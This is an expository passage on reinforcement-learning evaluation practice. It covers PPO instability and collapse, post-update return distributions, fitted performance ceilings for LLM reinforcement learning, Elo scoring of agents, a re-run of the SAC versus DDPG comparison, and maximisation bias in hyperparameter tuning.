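A PPO agent learns only from data that its own policy has just collected, so an update that helped in familiar situations can lead the agent into situations it has rarely met. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. The critic's training targets depend partly on its own predictions, so the targets change as it learns, and an error in one prediction can spread to others. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) contrasts this with supervised learning, where the objective stays the same throughout training.

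Overly large updates are a further cause, and PPO has a mechanism to limit them. In each round, the current policy collects a batch of data. The agent then passes over the batch several times, changing the network a little each time. For each recorded action, PPO computes the ratio r between the probability the new policy gives to the action and the probability the old one gave it. It also estimates the advantage Â, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. PPO maximises the average of:

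min(r × Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)

The clip function limits the value of r used in the objective to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For example, if ε = 0.2 and Â = 1, the objective rises as r goes from 1 to 1.2 and then stays at 1.2, so making the action even more likely doesn't increase it. But r itself can still go well past 1.2, because all the probabilities come from one network and updates based on other records change them too. The clipped term then has zero gradient, so it doesn't push r back.

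Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, directly tested the effect of large policy changes. They trained PPO to control 512 different simulated robot bodies and varied how strongly the algorithm constrained the policy to stay close to its earlier versions. With a weak constraint, the success rate levelled off early. When they resumed such a run from a checkpoint with a stronger constraint, it immediately began to improve again and eventually matched runs that had used the stronger constraint from the start. Weakening the constraint in a good run lowered its success rate to that of the weakly constrained runs. Changing the learning rate could not make up for a constraint that was too weak.

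PPO's updates can also grow as its policy becomes less random. On continuous tasks, the policy usually draws each action from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gradient of the log-probability of action a with respect to μ is (a − μ) / σ². A typical action lies about one σ from the mean, so the gradient's size is about 1/σ. If σ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, the gradient grows from about 2 to about 20. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links this shrinking σ to plasticity loss, both formally and in experiments.

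### Collapse in long runs

In 2023 Shibhansh Dohare, Qingfeng Lan and Rupam Mahmood reported that PPO can collapse if training goes on long enough. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained PPO on a simulated ant for 50 million steps without changing the task. The average return of 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. During training, most of the network's units became almost inactive and its weights kept growing.

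Stopping at 2 million steps, the length of the robot runs in Chan and colleagues' comparison, would have shown a curve that was still rising. None of the measures above can detect a collapse that happens after the run ends.

Dohare and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising large weights, but the weights then became so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. A method that also resets a tiny share of the least-used units at every step performed better overall. Other work describes different symptoms. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the policy changed more with each update as PPO deteriorated. Limiting the size of the weights kept these changes small and let performance keep improving. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) links collapse to the network's internal representations of the agent's observations.

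It is harder to say how common collapse is. *Weight Clipping* reproduced it on several simulated robots with CleanRL's default settings, but other robots showed no collapse, and the paper plots only the tasks where it happened. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the 2023 evidence as somewhat ad hoc and tests for lost plasticity across several environments and kinds of change. The ant result is convincing for that task and those settings, but the moderate degradation that Echevarrieta and colleagues found is probably a better guide to a typical PPO run of ordinary length.

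### One update away from failure

Two policies with the same return can differ in how easily the next update ruins them. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*. They applied a single update, computed from a random batch of data, to a checkpoint and recorded the updated policy's return. They did this 1,000 times, starting from the same checkpoint each time but using a different batch. The resulting returns form the checkpoint's post-update return distribution.

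They did this for 600 policies, taking ten checkpoints from each of 20 runs of PPO, SAC and TD3. The environments and the tested policies involved no randomness, so the differences in return came entirely from the updates. To summarise the bad outcomes, they used the left-tail probability:

LTP = probability that 0 ≤ Y < ½ × mode(Y)

Y is the return after an update, and the mode is its most common value. If 900 updates lead to a return of about 4,000 and 100 lead to about 500, the mode is about 4,000, the left-tail probability is 10%, and the mean is about 3,650. Another policy could have the same mean with no bad outcomes if every update led to a return of about 3,650.

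Rahn and colleagues found that policies with similar average returns had very different spreads of return. For some policies, about one update in ten cut the return by at least half. A policy damaged by an update usually moved just like an undamaged one until it made a misstep. In Walker2d the robot then fell and the episode ended, while in HalfCheetah it got stuck in a position that earned little reward and only sometimes recovered.

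Stable policies may be close to unstable ones in weight space. Rahn and colleagues blended the weights of pairs of policies, θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, and tested the policies in between. Return hardly ever collapsed along the way when both policies came from the same run, even if they were hundreds of thousands of updates apart, but it often collapsed when they came from different runs.

They also tried rejecting risky updates. Before accepting an update to a TD3 policy, their procedure compares the policy's worst post-update returns with and without the update, and discards the update if it lowers them too much. After 40 updates, the left-tail probability had fallen more than with ordinary TD3. But each of the 600 distributions took 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, for a total of up to 1 million steps, as many as an entire SAC or TD3 run in the study. An algorithm that used such tests during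 training would look far less sample-efficient if researchers counted those steps.

In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) looked for a way to make PPO's policies robust to updates with less computation. They suspected that policies become unstable when the critic's predictions do not follow changes in the actual return. Their version of PPO uses a critic that predicts a distribution of returns, and it lowers the estimated advantage of actions where this distribution has heavy tails. They trained each algorithm on four tasks with ten seeds. The table gives the correlation between the critic's predictions and the actual returns after updates to ordinary PPO, followed by the standard deviation of post-update returns for three methods.

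| Task | Correlation, PPO | Spread, PPO | Spread, rejecting updates | Spread, heavy-tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| Walker2d | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by 75% on Walker2d and Hopper, with similar returns, but increased it by more than half on HalfCheetah, where the critic already guided the policy well. This pattern fits the explanation, but four tasks are too few to rule out others. Unlike the left-tail probability, the standard deviation also counts unusually good outcomes as instability.

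A policy's sensitivity to updates matters most if training will continue. If a company freezes a policy, the policy's post-update distribution is only indirect evidence of robustness. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a fragile policy may also perform poorly when a real robot differs slightly from the simulator, but they did not test this on a robot.

### Deciding when a run has converged

Stability "after convergence" depends on where the convergence phase starts, and a slow run may still be improving in a fixed final window. Chan and colleagues divided each run into three equal parts and calculated their measures in each. In their experiments, the rankings were extremely similar across the three parts, so they reported only the last.

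Echevarrieta and colleagues let the curve decide. They consider the run close to convergence at test t if:

(best score from t onwards) − Rₜ < standard deviation of the scores from t onwards

To rule out a single lucky test, they require another qualifying test within a window of 10% of the run. The convergence phase then starts at the first such test, with limits that prevent any phase from becoming too short. They also trained for 50% longer than usual to make convergence more likely. On average, the phase began 31% of the way through these extended runs on Hopper and 85% on LunarLander. The starting point varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points on Hopper.

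Instability can make this condition easier to meet. At 700,000 steps, B scores 90, which is 10 below its later best, and its scores from there on have a standard deviation of about 11, so the test qualifies. If B had scored 92 on the next test instead of dropping to 70, the standard deviation would have been about 4 and the 700,000-step test would not have qualified. Here the window prevents the rule from declaring convergence too early, because B has no other qualifying test nearby, but a run with repeated drops could count as converged while it was still improving. The rule also needs later scores, so it can be applied to a finished run but can't be used to decide when to stop training.

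Some runs may not have a level to settle at. Chan and colleagues tested whether Atari learning curves behave like accumulated random shocks, which have no fixed level or trend to return to. They rejected this hypothesis for 72% of the curves, and for 92% when they used the changes between scores instead. They conclude that the curves are closer to accumulated shocks, but the 72% rejection rate suggests that most of the original curves fluctuate around a trend.

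### Stable at a low level

An agent that scores 20 on every test has no spread, no drops and no drawdown, so by these measures it is as stable as run A, which stays at 80. Its degradation is undefined (0/0). Chan and colleagues partly deal with this by dividing their training measures by the range of performance, defined as the 95th percentile of the scores minus the starting score. For an agent that climbs from 20 to 100, a spread of 4 points becomes 4/80 = 0.05. For one that starts at 20 and never gets above 22, it becomes 4/2 = 2. A constant agent still gives 0/0, so stability figures need to be reported with the level of return.

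A policy can keep changing while its return stays constant. In the stagnating runs of Beukman and colleagues, the success rate stayed flat while the policy changed substantially in every round. The policy was moving back and forth around a good solution without getting closer to it, which the learning curve alone would not have shown.

### What the best checkpoint conceals

Keeping the best checkpoint is sensible for someone who wants one good policy to freeze and use. But it hides the algorithm's instability, because a curve of the best score so far never falls, even when the current policy gets worse. Smoothing also hides instability, though less so, and Echevarrieta and colleagues warn that it can make the last policy look like the best one.

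Luck also inflates the best validation score. Suppose a run produces 20 policies that all have a true return of 80, and the average of five validation episodes has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 20 averages will typically be about 99. Choosing that policy does no harm, since all 20 are equally good, but reporting its validation score would overstate its return by about 19 points. Running new episodes for the chosen policy removes this bias. Echevarrieta and colleagues used different starting states for validation and for their estimates of true return. As in supervised learning, this separates the data for choosing a policy from the data for scoring it, although both sets of episodes still come from the task on which the agent trained.

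Checkpoints help less when an agent learns while it is deployed. If B were controlling a warehouse robot, the drop at 800,000 steps would already have happened by the time anyone could restore the policy from 700,000. A researcher who trains in a simulator can report the returns of both the last policy and the selected one to show how much the result depends on the selection.

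## Asymptotic gains: long runs and fitted ceilings

Asymptotic performance is the level that an algorithm's return would approach if training continued forever. Nobody can observe it, because every run ends. When a curve has flattened by the end of a run, researchers infer that it would have stayed flat.

The invented run A scored 80 on its last seven tests, and its ten scores are consistent with at least four futures. The score could stay at 80, increase by a point every million steps, rise again after a temporary plateau, or collapse, as PPO's did on the simulated ant.

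### Deciding that a curve has flattened

Echevarrieta and colleagues used a formal rule for convergence, but many researchers use something simpler. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to complete tasks with tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. They gave each run 1,000 updates, which had been enough to reach a plateau in every domain they tried. They considered the amount of training data sufficient if doubling it changed the success rate by less than 2 points. For example, going from 256 to 512 training environments raised success from 31.2% to 31.5%. The rule is easy to apply, but a curve that gained 1.9 points with every doubling would also satisfy it, even though it would gain 19 points over ten doublings.

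A late rise or fall can overturn any such decision. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *More Methods, Better Agents?*, compared ten methods of self-distillation, in which a language model learns partly from a version of itself that sees extra information during training. They ran each method, and the standard algorithm GRPO, for 100 steps on four benchmarks with models of three sizes, testing every five steps. On ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, eight of the eleven algorithms finished at 0.83 with the smallest model. Two of the other three scored almost 14, so the eight flat curves did not show the best the model could do.

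Success rates on ALFWorld's household tasks both rose and fell late in training. With the medium-sized model, the method AgentOPSD reached 60.0% at step 35, scored at most 4.3% on every test from step 45 to step 70, and finished at 79.3%. Another method, OCSD, reached 85.0% at step 60 and finished at 51.4%. Nine of the 132 runs ended at least 20 points below their best test score.

### A curve with a ceiling in its formula

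Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve. They mostly trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. Every 100 training steps they had the model answer 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each, and recorded the pass rate, the share of answers that were correct. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

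R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. When C equals C_mid, the fraction is 1/2, so the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises. As C grows, (C_mid / C)^B shrinks towards zero and R(C) approaches A.

To fit the curve, Khatri and colleagues tried ceilings from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, each with many values of C_mid. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, because the pass rate rises almost in a straight line there, which would distort the fit.

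The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues first tested single design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and trained the stable ones for longer. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed one component at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest runs took between 30,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. Three repeat runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

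### Two batch sizes compared

The published fits include one for ScaleRL with its usual batch of 768 answers per update (A = 0.610, B = 1.92, C_mid = 2,542) and one for a batch size of 2,048 (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909). Suppose both runs start from a pass rate of 0.25, an illustrative value. For the smaller batch, (2,542 / 8,000)^1.92 = 0.111 after 8,000 GPU-hours, so the run has made 1 / 1.111 = 90% of its total gain of 0.610 − 0.25 = 0.36. Its pass rate is 0.25 + 0.324 = 0.574.

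| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.504 | 0.311 |
| 8,000 | 0.574 | 0.397 |
| 16,000 | 0.600 | 0.510 |
| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.617 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.636 |
| Ceiling | 0.610 | 0.645 |

The larger batch is far behind at 4,000 GPU-hours and takes the lead only after about 42,000. A researcher who compared final scores at 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller batch, although the larger one has the higher fitted ceiling. This is the main practical argument for fitting ceilings. Khatri and colleagues found the same pattern, with small batches looking better early and losing their lead later.

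### How well early data predicted later scores

For the 100,000-hour run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 0.645. The rest of the run closely followed the extrapolated curve. Fitting the full run gave 0.655, well within the margin of error. They did the same for a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, extrapolating from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000, and for the 16,000-hour runs, extrapolating from the halfway point.

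The 100,000-hour forecast was fairly easy, because the fitted curve implies that the model had already made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours. With the starting pass rate assumed above, the second half of the run would add only 0.019, less than the margin of error, so a forecast of no further improvement would have been almost as accurate. The Scout forecast was a harder test, because the same assumption gives a rise of about 0.037 between 16,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours.

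The method also works only for runs that stay stable, because the fitted curve never falls. The baseline algorithm deteriorated after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. A recipe based on GRPO became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. For such an algorithm, the fitted ceiling is the level it might have approached had it stayed stable. Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of answers cut off at the length limit as a warning sign.

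### Which choices moved the ceiling

Some changes raised the fitted ceiling by more than the margin of error, while others mainly changed how fast the model approached it.

| Change | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic (32-bit) in the output layer of the baseline | 0.52 → 0.61 |
| Longer answers in ScaleRL, from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 → 0.645 |
| Batch size of 512, 768 or 2,048 | 0.605, 0.610, 0.645 |
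| Larger model (Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model) | 0.610 → 0.710 |
| 8, 16, 24 or 32 answers per problem, with the same total batch | 0.585, 0.610, 0.590, 0.595 |

The ceiling also depended on the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates. Two newer losses, CISPO and GSPO, reached much higher ceilings than DAPO, a variant of GRPO. DAPO's ceiling also varied with its clipping threshold, which limits the size of policy changes.

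Khatri and colleagues treat the number of answers per problem as unimportant, although the ceilings for 8 and 16 answers differ by 0.025, slightly more than their own margin. They conclude that loss averaging, reward scaling within a batch and the selection of training problems mainly affect speed. In asynchronous training, some processors generate answers while others update the model. The main text reports that two ways of organising this reached similar ceilings at different speeds, but an appendix lists the choice between them among the few that shift the ceiling.

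A design choice may not have a fixed effect on the ceiling. The 32-bit arithmetic added 0.09 to the baseline's ceiling, but removing it from the complete ScaleRL recipe made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model. Every version of ScaleRL with one component removed had a ceiling within 0.02 of the others. To compare their speeds, Khatri and colleagues set all the ceilings to the average and fitted B again. B was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the version with the DAPO loss.

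The early comparisons also relied on more extrapolation. ScaleRL's curve reaches only about 70% of its total gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, so a ceiling estimated from a run of that length depends partly on the shape of the fitted formula.

### Other curves through the same points

Researchers who study the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, usually fit a power law:

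R(C) = A − D / C^B

Here D is another fitted constant. The sigmoid takes almost exactly this form when C is much larger than C_mid, so the two curves agree late in a run, but they can still give very different ceilings. Khatri and colleagues fitted both to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the 100,000-hour run. The power law gave a ceiling of 1.0 when they left out the first 1,500 hours and 0.74 when they left out the first 5,000. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The power law got the ceiling right only when they fitted it to late data, such as the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The later scores clearly supported the sigmoid in this case, but that check isn't possible with only the early part of a run.

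*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fits a straight line to the score against the logarithm of computation instead of estimating a ceiling. On this line, each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the score. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models of different sizes on chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. Most of their runs ended well before the curve flattened, and they argue that a sigmoid's ceiling cannot be identified reliably from such data.

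This works over a limited range. In the example above, the larger batch gains 0.113 between 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours. A straight line that adds 0.113 with every doubling would reach 0.81 at 100,000 GPU-hours, where the sigmoid gives 0.636, and would exceed 1, which is impossible, at about 324,000. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of curve on language models trained with GRPO. Both fitted the observed range about equally well but diverged beyond it, and which one predicted later scores better depended on the run and the benchmark. They caution that the fitted values do not establish long-run ceilings.

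A common check on a fitted ceiling is to remove some of the data and fit the curve again. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), on training a model to prove theorems, uses the same sigmoid as Khatri and colleagues. Its fitted ceiling varied by 1.1% when the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, or a random half of the points, was left out. The paper therefore treats smaller differences between methods with caution and uses the ceiling to supplement long runs, not replace them. The check tests whether the estimate is stable, but not whether the formula is right, because a wrong curve can give the same wrong ceiling each time. The score is also the cumulative share of training theorems solved, which cannot fall even if the model forgets how to prove some of them.

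### Elo scores for a single agent

Another difficulty with fitting a curve to the average return is that a task's designers choose the size of its rewards. A game may give a much larger reward for reaching a new level than for defeating an enemy, so the return can jump while the agent's skill improves gradually. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) replaced the average return with a version of the Elo score used to rate chess players. They trained agents on Starpilot, a space-shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game with dungeons, both of which generate new levels automatically.

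Neither game has an opponent, so Zheng and colleagues created contests between agents. Each trained agent played the same reserved set of 1,024 game instances. For every pair of agents, the one with the higher return on an instance won that instance, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They then found the ratings that best explained all the win rates, using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual Elo scale, the predicted chance that agent i beats agent j is:

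P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Eⱼ − Eᵢ) / 400))

An agent that beats another on 717 of the 1,024 instances wins 70% of their contests, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 147 points. Zheng and colleagues set the rating of an agent that acts at random to 0.

When Zheng and colleagues used the best model size for each computation budget, the Elo score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 241 points on Starpilot and 224 on Craftax, enough to beat an agent given a tenth as much on roughly 80% and 78% of instances. They fitted the lines to budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations and tested them on larger ones.

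| Budget (operations) | Starpilot, predicted | Starpilot, measured | Craftax, predicted | Craftax, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The 80-point error at 10¹⁹ changes the expected win rate by about 11 percentage points. The same kind of line did worse with average return. On Starpilot it fitted the smaller budgets well but extrapolated poorly, and on Craftax it did not fit even the smaller budgets.

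The Craftax scores may show the start of a plateau. The measured score at 10¹⁸ comes from the best of several model sizes tried. The size that the scaling law recommended scored 2,063, a gain of 123 points over the last tenfold increase and about half of what the line predicts. A straight line has no ceiling, so it cannot show whether the slowdown will last. At much smaller budgets on Craftax, a smaller model briefly overtook a larger one, which then regained the lead. Zheng and colleagues think that the agents were giving up fighting in favor of a more rewarding skill, entering the dungeon, and that this let a small model reuse its capacity. They connect this to ray interference, in which one source of reward suppresses learning about another, and doubt that a single scaling law can hold for every environment.

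Elo scores also discard the size of the difference between agents. If one agent scored 99 on every instance and another scored 98, the first would win every contest, and the model would push their ratings apart without limit. If both reached the maximum, every contest would be a tie. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an Elo score is relative to the group of agents compared and has no direct meaning in the task, so they also report that their largest Craftax run scored 54.0% on the benchmark, against 20.6% for the previous best published result. That run used 135 billion frames and the earlier one 4 billion, so the comparison shows how high the algorithm can score but doesn't measure its sample efficiency.

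### Scores that cannot pass 100%

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so late gains look small even when they matter. A model that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its failures, but the one-point gain is within Khatri and colleagues' margin of error. Researchers can transform the score before fitting a curve, and the choice of transformation determines which gains look large. He and colleagues use:

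L = −log(max(p, 0.01))

Here p is the success rate, log is the natural logarithm, and the minimum of 0.01 keeps L finite when the model fails every task. They also tried the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which fitted about as well, and the untransformed success rate, which fitted worse. The table shows the effect of a one-point gain at different levels.

| Gain in success | Fall in −log p | Rise in logit | Share of failures removed |
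|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 0.405 | 0.416 | 1% |
| 50% to 51% | 0.020 | 0.040 | 2% |
| 98% to 99% | 0.010 | 0.703 | 50% |

The logit, like the failure rate, makes late gains look large. On a linear scale, L = −log p magnifies only early gains. On a logarithmic scale, it brings out late gains, and the step from 98% to 99% appears as a halving of L.

He and colleagues fitted L(D) = K × D^(−α) + L∞, where D is the amount of one kind of data and L∞ is the part of L that more data cannot reduce. The exponent α was 0.41 for the number of environments, 0.26 for the number of tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts at the same task, which suggests that adding varied environments helps most. The fitted L∞ was 0.10, which implies a ceiling of e^(−0.10), or about 90% success.

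That ceiling is far above the scores that He and colleagues measured. The model never got above 31.5% in the sweep they used to choose their settings, and their largest validation run reached 51.3%. When they fixed L∞ at 0, 0.10 or 0.15, which implies ceilings of 100%, 90% or 86%, the exponent for environments rose only from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.44. The ranking of the three kinds of data stayed the same, and He and colleagues claim only that ranking.

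Even the exponents need caution. In the sweep for choosing settings, going from 64 to 256 environments raised success from 28.1% to 31.2%, which lowers L by about 8%, whereas the slopes reported for the same range would lower it by about 41%. The forecast was more accurate. From small budgets and two smaller models, He et al. predicted a success rate of 51.7% for a larger model with four times the largest of those budgets, and measured 51.3%. This supports their advice on how to use the next increase in budget, but a run that reaches 51% is a weak test of a ceiling at 90%.

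### What counts as progress for a language model

Language models can try a problem several times, so researchers also report Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. Its Pass@1 is 10% and its Pass@1024 is practically 100%. After training, it has a 90% chance on six of the problems and no chance on the other four, so its Pass@1 rises to 54% but its Pass@1024 falls to 60%.

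Cheng and colleagues found this pattern often, especially in mathematics. Exceptions included the planning task BoxNet, where training on mathematics raised one model's Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, Pass@1 kept rising with more reinforcement learning, while Pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. The same run can therefore appear to be still improving or to have reached its ceiling, depending on how many attempts the researchers allow.

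*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 studies, warns that a higher score can mean a higher ceiling, faster progress towards the same ceiling, or a change in how the researchers measured the score. It asks researchers to report the amount of unique data, how often the model reused it, the computation used for training and for answering, and the test procedure.

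Many papers leave out such information. Zhong and colleagues checked the source papers of the ten self-distillation methods and found repeated evaluations for only one method, an analysis of training failures for five, and measured costs for three. No paper included all three.

Their own comparison shows why these omissions matter. GRPO scored 49.7 on average over the 12 combinations of benchmark and model size. Only two of the ten newer methods beat that average, PCSD with 54.3 and AgentOPSD with 51.3. PCSD did not come first in any combination and beat GRPO in only six. AgentOPSD ranked second by final score but ninth by area under the learning curve, behind GRPO.

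The new methods also took longer to train in 112 of the 120 comparisons with GRPO, and scored lower in 58 of those. On ALFWorld, AgentOPSD averaged 68.1% after 100 steps, against 58.1% for GRPO. When Zhong and colleagues stopped AgentOPSD after the time GRPO had needed, it had reached only 37.6%.

Zhong and colleagues tested every finished policy with eight random seeds but trained each method only once per combination. The repeated tests measure variation in evaluation but not in training, and training variation could account for part of PCSD's 4.6-point lead.

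## Tuning on the test task: SAC and DDPG on Half-Cheetah run again

A comparison between algorithms also depends on how researchers chose each one's hyperparameters. Without a test set like the one in the house-price example, reinforcement-learning researchers usually try several settings on a task, keep the best, and report its score on the same task. Patterson and colleagues re-ran a well-known experiment to see how this affects the results.

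In 2018 Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced SAC and compared it with older algorithms, including Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), on simulated robots such as HalfCheetah. DDPG's policy always gives the same action in the same situation, so it explores by adding random noise to its actions, while SAC's policy is random. The published figure shows the average of five runs per algorithm, with the area between the best and worst run shaded.

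### Four attempts at one figure

Patterson and colleagues first ran the original SAC code 30 times with its published settings. The SAC paper did not list DDPG's settings, so they pieced them together from a discussion in the code repository. They used the defaults of an older library, RLLab, and matched the batch size, replay buffer and network to SAC's. SAC's average was lower than in the original figure, and the shaded area was wider.

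They also found a possible bug in RLLab. When an episode reached its time limit, the code could treat the last state as a true ending, which would teach the agent to expect no further reward from that state. DDPG scored differently with and without this code. Nobody knows whether the original DDPG runs used it.

The SAC code contained several choices that the paper had not reported, including 10,000 random steps at the start of training. When Patterson and colleagues added these steps in their second attempt, their average closely matched the published one, but the shaded area was still wider.

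The extra width comes partly from using more runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between the best and worst runs is typically 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 4.1 with 30. A figure with 30 runs should therefore look less stable, even if the algorithm is the same.

In the third attempt, Patterson and colleagues kept only the best five of the 30 seeds, and this came closest to the published figure. They call this bad practice and did it only to reproduce the figure. RLLab included code for selecting seeds this way. With normally distributed scores, the best five of 30 average about 1.4 standard deviations above the true mean and span only about one standard deviation, so selecting them raises the curve and narrows the shading. The match does not prove that Haarnoja and colleagues selected seeds, because five unselected runs would also have had a narrower spread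 than 30, and the random phase alone had already reproduced the average.

The last attempt gave DDPG simpler exploration noise and better settings from the published benchmarks of Spinning Up, an educational library. Evidence supporting the simpler noise appeared in the same year as the SAC paper, so Haarnoja and colleagues probably did not know of it. Without the random phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. Adding the phase significantly improved both algorithms.

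The published gap on HalfCheetah therefore can't be credited to SAC's learning rule alone. But the re-run covers only one robot, and both sets of hyperparameters came from other people's tuning, so it doesn't show which algorithm would perform better if both were tuned equally thoroughly.

Weak baselines are easy to produce by accident. In another experiment, Patterson and colleagues ran a DQN implementation on LunarLander with default settings from another task. It failed, and a simple alternative algorithm looked much better. After a little tuning, DQN performed very well. Retuning similarly improved Rainbow in the dispute over SimPLe.

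### The best of many noisy scores

Tuning can also make an algorithm look better than it is, just as luck inflates a run's best validation score. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings that all have a true average return of 100, and estimates each average from a few runs with a standard error of 10. The highest estimate will be about 115 on average.

This is maximisation bias. In symbols:

E[max Ḡₕ] ≥ max E[Ḡₕ]

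Here Ḡₕ is the estimated return of setting h, E is the expected value, and the maximum runs over all settings tried. The left side is the score the researcher reports on average, and the right side is the true return of the best setting. The table shows how the reported score grows with the number of settings when every setting has a true average of 100.

| Settings tried | Expected best score, standard error 10 | Expected best score with six times as many runs |
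|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 | 106 |
| 100 | 125 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 113 |

If a researcher tries 100 settings of a new algorithm and 10 of an identical baseline, the new algorithm will appear to be 10 points better. Extra runs reduce this bias but do not remove it. The bias can also lead a researcher to abandon a useful new idea because the baseline's score is inflated.

Real settings differ in quality, so the bias may be smaller than in this example. To see how often it occurs, Patterson and colleagues simulated 1,000 tuning experiments with DQN on Mountain Car, a small task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They varied the learning rate, the size of the replay buffer and how often DQN refreshed the copy of its network used to compute training targets. About 96% of the experiments overstated the average return of the best setting, though this percentage doesn't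 show how large the errors were.

### Two-stage tuning and fresh seeds

The usual remedy is to run every setting on a few seeds, pick the one with the best average, and then run only that setting on new seeds, usually many more. The researcher reports only the new results. In the example above, those would average about 100, however many settings the researcher had tried.

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured how much scores can worsen between the two sets of seeds. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, with several automatic search methods. These included random search and DEHB, which gives many settings a short trial and continues only with the promising ones. Each search had a budget of ten full training runs, and each chosen setting then ran on ten new seeds. The scores below are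 costs, so lower is better.

| Seeds used to score each setting | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

On the tuning seeds, DEHB's settings looked at least as good as random search's in every row but the last. On new seeds they did far worse, and when DEHB used one, three or five seeds, their cost was more than four times what it had been on the tuning seeds. A paper that reported its own method on tuning seeds and the baseline on new ones would therefore make a very unfair comparison.

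Eimer and colleagues conclude that performance on new seeds generally got worse with more than three tuning seeds, and suggest that scoring each setting on many seeds makes the search harder. Random search was an exception on two control tasks, doing about as well with ten seeds as with three on Acrobot and slightly better on Pendulum.

*Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses different seeds for tuning and for its reported curves. Its tuning program tries 200 settings on seeds numbered from 100,000 upwards, so the two sets can't overlap.

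Even with fresh seeds, the researcher can't be sure that the first stage picked the best setting. Suppose settings X and Y have true averages of 100 and 110, and the researcher estimates each from ten runs with a standard error of 10. The first stage will pick X about 24% of the time. If the researcher then runs X 100 more times, the 95% interval will extend about 6 points either side of an estimate near 100, and will usually exclude 110. The interval is accurate for X but misleading as an estimate of how well the algorithm performs when well tuned. Patterson and colleagues add that the procedure is wasteful because it discards all the first-stage runs.

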